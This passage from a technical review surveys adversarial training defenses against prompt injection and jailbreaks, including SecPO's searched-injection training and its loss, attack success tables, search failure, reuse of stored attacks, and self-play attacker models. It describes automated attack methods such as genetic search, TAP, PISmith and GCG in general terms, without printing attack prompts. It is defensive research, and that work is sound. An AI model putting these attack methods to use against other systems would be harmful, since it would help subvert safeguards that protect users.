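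In their bound, too, robustness depends on the singular values of W, which should be neither very large nor very small. They therefore added to CAT a penalty on the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values. In tests with six language models and six jailbreak attacks, this gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness.

However, the theory doesn't address the main difficulty with text, which is that tokens are discrete. It assumes inputs are lists of real numbers that an attacker can change gradually, so it explains how robustness can carry over from one continuous space to another, but not how it persists when an attacker replaces one token with another. A decrease in the upper bound on the error also doesn't prove that the error itself decreases.

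### Training on searched injections

The alternative is to run the text search despite the compute it takes. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) did this for prompt injection. It started from Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defense that trains a model on injections built from fixed templates. Each training example has a good response, which carries out the user's task, and a bad one, which follows the injection.

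*SecPO* replaces the fixed injection in each example with the best of 240 candidates, found through eight searches of 30 rounds each. In each round, an attacker model proposes an injection, the current version of the model being trained responds, and a third model scores from 1 to 10 how far the response followed the injection. The attacker model gets the scores and comments before the next round. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 graphics cards.

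They also changed the loss. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimization, DPO, a common way to train on pairs of responses. Let the lead be the log probability of the good response minus that of the bad one. The two losses are:

DPO: −log σ( β · [ trained model's lead on injected input − original model's lead on injected input ] )

SecPO: −log σ( β · [ trained model's lead on injected input − original model's lead on clean input ] )

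where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β = 0.1. DPO measures progress from the original model's behavior under attack, which is poor. Suppose that the original model's lead is −100 on an injected input and 100 on the clean one. When the trained model's lead reaches zero, it still has no preference for the good response. The DPO loss is already down to 0.00005, so training almost ignores the example from then on. The SecPO loss is 10, and the example keeps nearly its full weight. For any single example the two losses push the weights in the same direction, so the change only affects how much each example counts.

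Chen and colleagues tested the models with three attacks that they had not used in training. Genetic and TAP search for an injection with up to 800 attempts per case. PISmith trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning against the finished defense and then makes ten attempts. These are the success rates on Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Training | Fixed attacks | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
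| None | 98.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Fixed injections, DPO | 1.8 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 95.1 |
| Searched injections, DPO | 2.3 | 29.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| Searched injections, SecPO | 1.4 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 |

Fixed injections succeeded in only 1.8% of cases against the model trained on them, but the genetic search succeeded in 89.1%. Training on searched injections cut the search's success rate to 29.2%, and the new loss cut it further to 12.3%. The improvement didn't show up under fixed attacks, whose success rate rose slightly, to 2.3%, with training on searched injections. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability stayed between 46.9% and 47.5% for all four models, so the robustness didn't come from general refusal.

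The adaptive tests used 1,024 cases, and the 95% confidence intervals for 29.2% and 12.3% are far apart. Chen and colleagues did not run the three held-out attacks on a Llama model that combined the new loss with fixed injections, so it is unclear how much the new loss would achieve by itself.

They also tried continuous attacks, adding ten trainable word vectors to each injection in one of three positions and optimizing them for five or ten steps. None of the six trials did better than training on fixed text. Attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for fixed text. Some of the models also lost a lot of ability. In one trial, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46.7% to 25.9%.

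But they scored these trials only with fixed attacks. Against fixed attacks, DPO with searched injections also did no better than fixed text, at 2.3%, although it cut the success of the genetic search by two thirds. Two of the continuous trials scored 2.2%. The lost ability is a good reason to reject these particular settings, but the success rates don't show how the models would have done against a real search.

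The setup also differed from CAT, which alters the vectors of words already in the request. Continuous training may also suit jailbreaks better than injected instructions, because a model can learn to refuse a harmful subject however the attack distorts the request, while an injected instruction is often harmless in itself.

### When the search stops succeeding

Chen and colleagues recorded the average score of the injections that the search selected during training. The run lasted about 75 steps (19,157 examples in batches of 256). With the SecPO loss, the search rarely found effective injections after about step 30, or for the last 60% of training.

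When a training attack on an image classifier suddenly stops working, it can be a sign of catastrophic overfitting. *SecPO*'s search uses no gradients, so gradient masking in the strict sense can't explain its failure. But a search over text can still fall far short of the strongest attack for other reasons. The counterpart of gradient masking is search failure, where the search finds nothing even though successful attacks exist.

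*SecPO*'s attacker model relies on the scores from earlier attempts. The search can fail if every candidate gets the lowest score, because the scores then don't show which ideas were close to working. PGD similarly can't make progress where the loss is flat. The attacker model may also keep proposing variations on the same idea, or refuse to help. Chen and colleagues observed such refusals from recent Gemini models, the family they used for the search. If the attacker model returns nothing, the program reuses the best earlier candidate with little change.

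The DPO run serves as a control for some of these problems. With the same attacker model and the same 240 attempts, the search found much more effective injections against the DPO model. General refusals or a badly designed search would have affected both runs. The comparison can't rule out that the search stalled only on the SecPO model.

The held-out attacks show that most of the robustness is real. After catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, a better attack succeeds on almost every image. The genetic search's success rate was 12.3%, down from 89.1% with fixed injections. If the curve had reflected only search failure, this search, with more than three times as many attempts, should have succeeded about as often as before. PISmith is the more independent check, because Genetic and TAP, like the training search, have a language model rewrite injections. PISmith's success rate fell even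 further, from 95.1% to 7.0%.

Some search failure remains, since the genetic search still broke about one case in eight. The share of cases that at least one attack can break is probably higher. If Genetic, TAP and PISmith all ran on the same 1,024 cases, that share is between 12.3% and 31.5%, depending on how much their successes overlap. *MixAT* counts every request that any attack can break, and doing the same here would give the actual share.

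With searched injections, the white-box attack GCG succeeded in 8.7% of cases against the DPO model and 5.8% against the SecPO model, well below the rates for the genetic search, which doesn't need the weights. On images, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign of gradient masking. On text, this is common even with ordinary models, as Ehghaghi and colleagues found with PAIR and GCG, so a low GCG success rate is weak evidence of robustness. Another attack, which requires the model's word vectors, succeeded slightly more often against the SecPO model (10.6%) than the DPO model (9.7%), so the new loss doesn't help against every attack.

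A more direct test would take injections that worked against the DPO model at each stage of training and try them on the SecPO model from the same stage. If many worked, that would show the search had missed effective attacks, while if few did, the low scores late in training would be easier to trust.

Even if the robustness is real, a failing search wastes computation. The program trains on the best candidate injection even when it fails, so most updates after step 30 probably used injections that the model already resisted. A stronger attacker model in the later steps might have exposed some of the weaknesses that the genetic search found afterwards.

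Defenses that do well against the attacks their developers tried have often failed against later attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a study in which attacks adapted to each of 12 recent defenses beat them, with success rates above 90%.

### Reusing stored attacks

Searching again for every new model would take a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues saved the injections from the Llama run and used them to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than three times as large. This training took seven hours on eight graphics cards and required no new search. The genetic search then succeeded against Qwen in 13.3% of cases, compared with 93.7% after training on fixed injections.

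The stored injections act like the attacks from fixed networks in ensemble adversarial training. Updating Qwen can't weaken them, so they can't fail the way a live search can. But they also don't target weaknesses specific to Qwen.

This drawback may have mattered with DPO. The genetic search succeeded in 60.9% of cases against Qwen trained on stored injections, compared with 29.2% against Llama trained on its own injections. With the SecPO loss, the figures were nearly equal, at 13.3% and 12.3%. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of storing the attacks.

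Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using SecOPD, a different training method, on the same Qwen model. They changed only the training injections, from unoptimized to stored ones. The attack success rate fell from 86.7% to 34.4% under the genetic search and from 9.0% to 0.4% under PISmith. On DTaP, a set of 1,838 attacks on AI agents that use tools, it fell from 48.4% to 15.5%.

*MixAT* found that attacks prepared in advance roughly doubled the success rate of later attacks. The results probably differ because of the source of the stored attacks. *MixAT* generated them all against the undefended model, while *SecPO*'s came from a series of increasingly robust versions of Llama. About 60% of *SecPO*'s stored injections date from after step 30, when few worked on Llama, but some may still have worked on Qwen.

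The robustness also extended to agents, although the training examples involved no tools. AgentDojo tests agents that handle messages, files and travel bookings. On 80 of its tasks, the genetic search succeeded in 7 cases against the SecPO version of Qwen, 63 against the version trained on fixed injections, and 9 against GPT-5.5, a much larger commercial model.

### Attackers that learn during training

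*SecPO*'s attacker model doesn't learn from one example to the next, and it starts each search again from templates. Reinforcement learning can instead train the attacker along with the defender, rewarding it when an attack works. The attacker can then reuse what it has learned and adapt as the defender changes. Training a second model is expensive, though, and Chen and colleagues considered it almost infeasible outside the largest AI companies.

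Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, reduced the computation needed by having one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender responds, and other models judge the result. The attacker also earns a reward when the defender refuses a harmless request, which discourages the defender from refusing everything. This training lowered attack success rates by up to 95% on models that had already had safety training.

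They also prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the game. A judge gives each response a score, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker to lower, and a plain refusal scores zero. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below zero. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would do better by always sending it. So no such prompt can exist at equilibrium, and the judge rates every response as safe.

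The proof requires an attacker that would find such a prompt if it existed, so it assumes a shortfall of zero. In practice, training can stabilize because the attacker has stopped improving, which looks like an equilibrium from the training scores alone.

When the attacker and defender share one set of weights, the same weights determine both the loss and the attack, as in FGSM training. An update that makes the model safer as a defender may also make it weaker as an attacker. If it does, the attack success rate falls both because the defender is safer and because the attacks are weaker. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) warns that the two roles can interfere, for example if the attacker starts refusing to write harmful attacks. The paper trains two separate models instead, so updating the defender does not directly change the attacker.

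Search failure can still occur when the attacker and defender are separate models. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) updated an attacker and a defender in turn. The attacks were effective and worked on other models, but became less varied as training went on. Reinforcement learning rewards whichever attacks currently work, so the attacker can settle on a few successful patterns. Once the defender learns to resist those, the attacker's success rate falls even if other kinds of attack would still work.

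Liu and colleagues saw the same narrowing of attacks when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender. When they trained both together, the attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning. Training the defender too seems to help, but Bullwinkel and colleagues' result suggests it isn't always enough. The two groups used different learning algorithms, which may explain part of the difference in their results. Researchers who train an attacker should therefore record how varied its attacks are as well as how often they succeed.

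*GPT-Red* (2026) applies this approach at a large scale. OpenAI trained the attacker model with as much computation as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a finished product, and then used the attacker in training its commercial models. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-Red trained against a varied set of defender models at the same time. That should make search failure less likely, because an attack that stops working on one defender can still earn a reward on another.

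OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. The two models came out four months apart and probably differ in many other ways, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. A test like *SecPO*'s would measure that effect directly by comparing the same model trained with and without the learning attacker, using attack methods that neither version was trained on.
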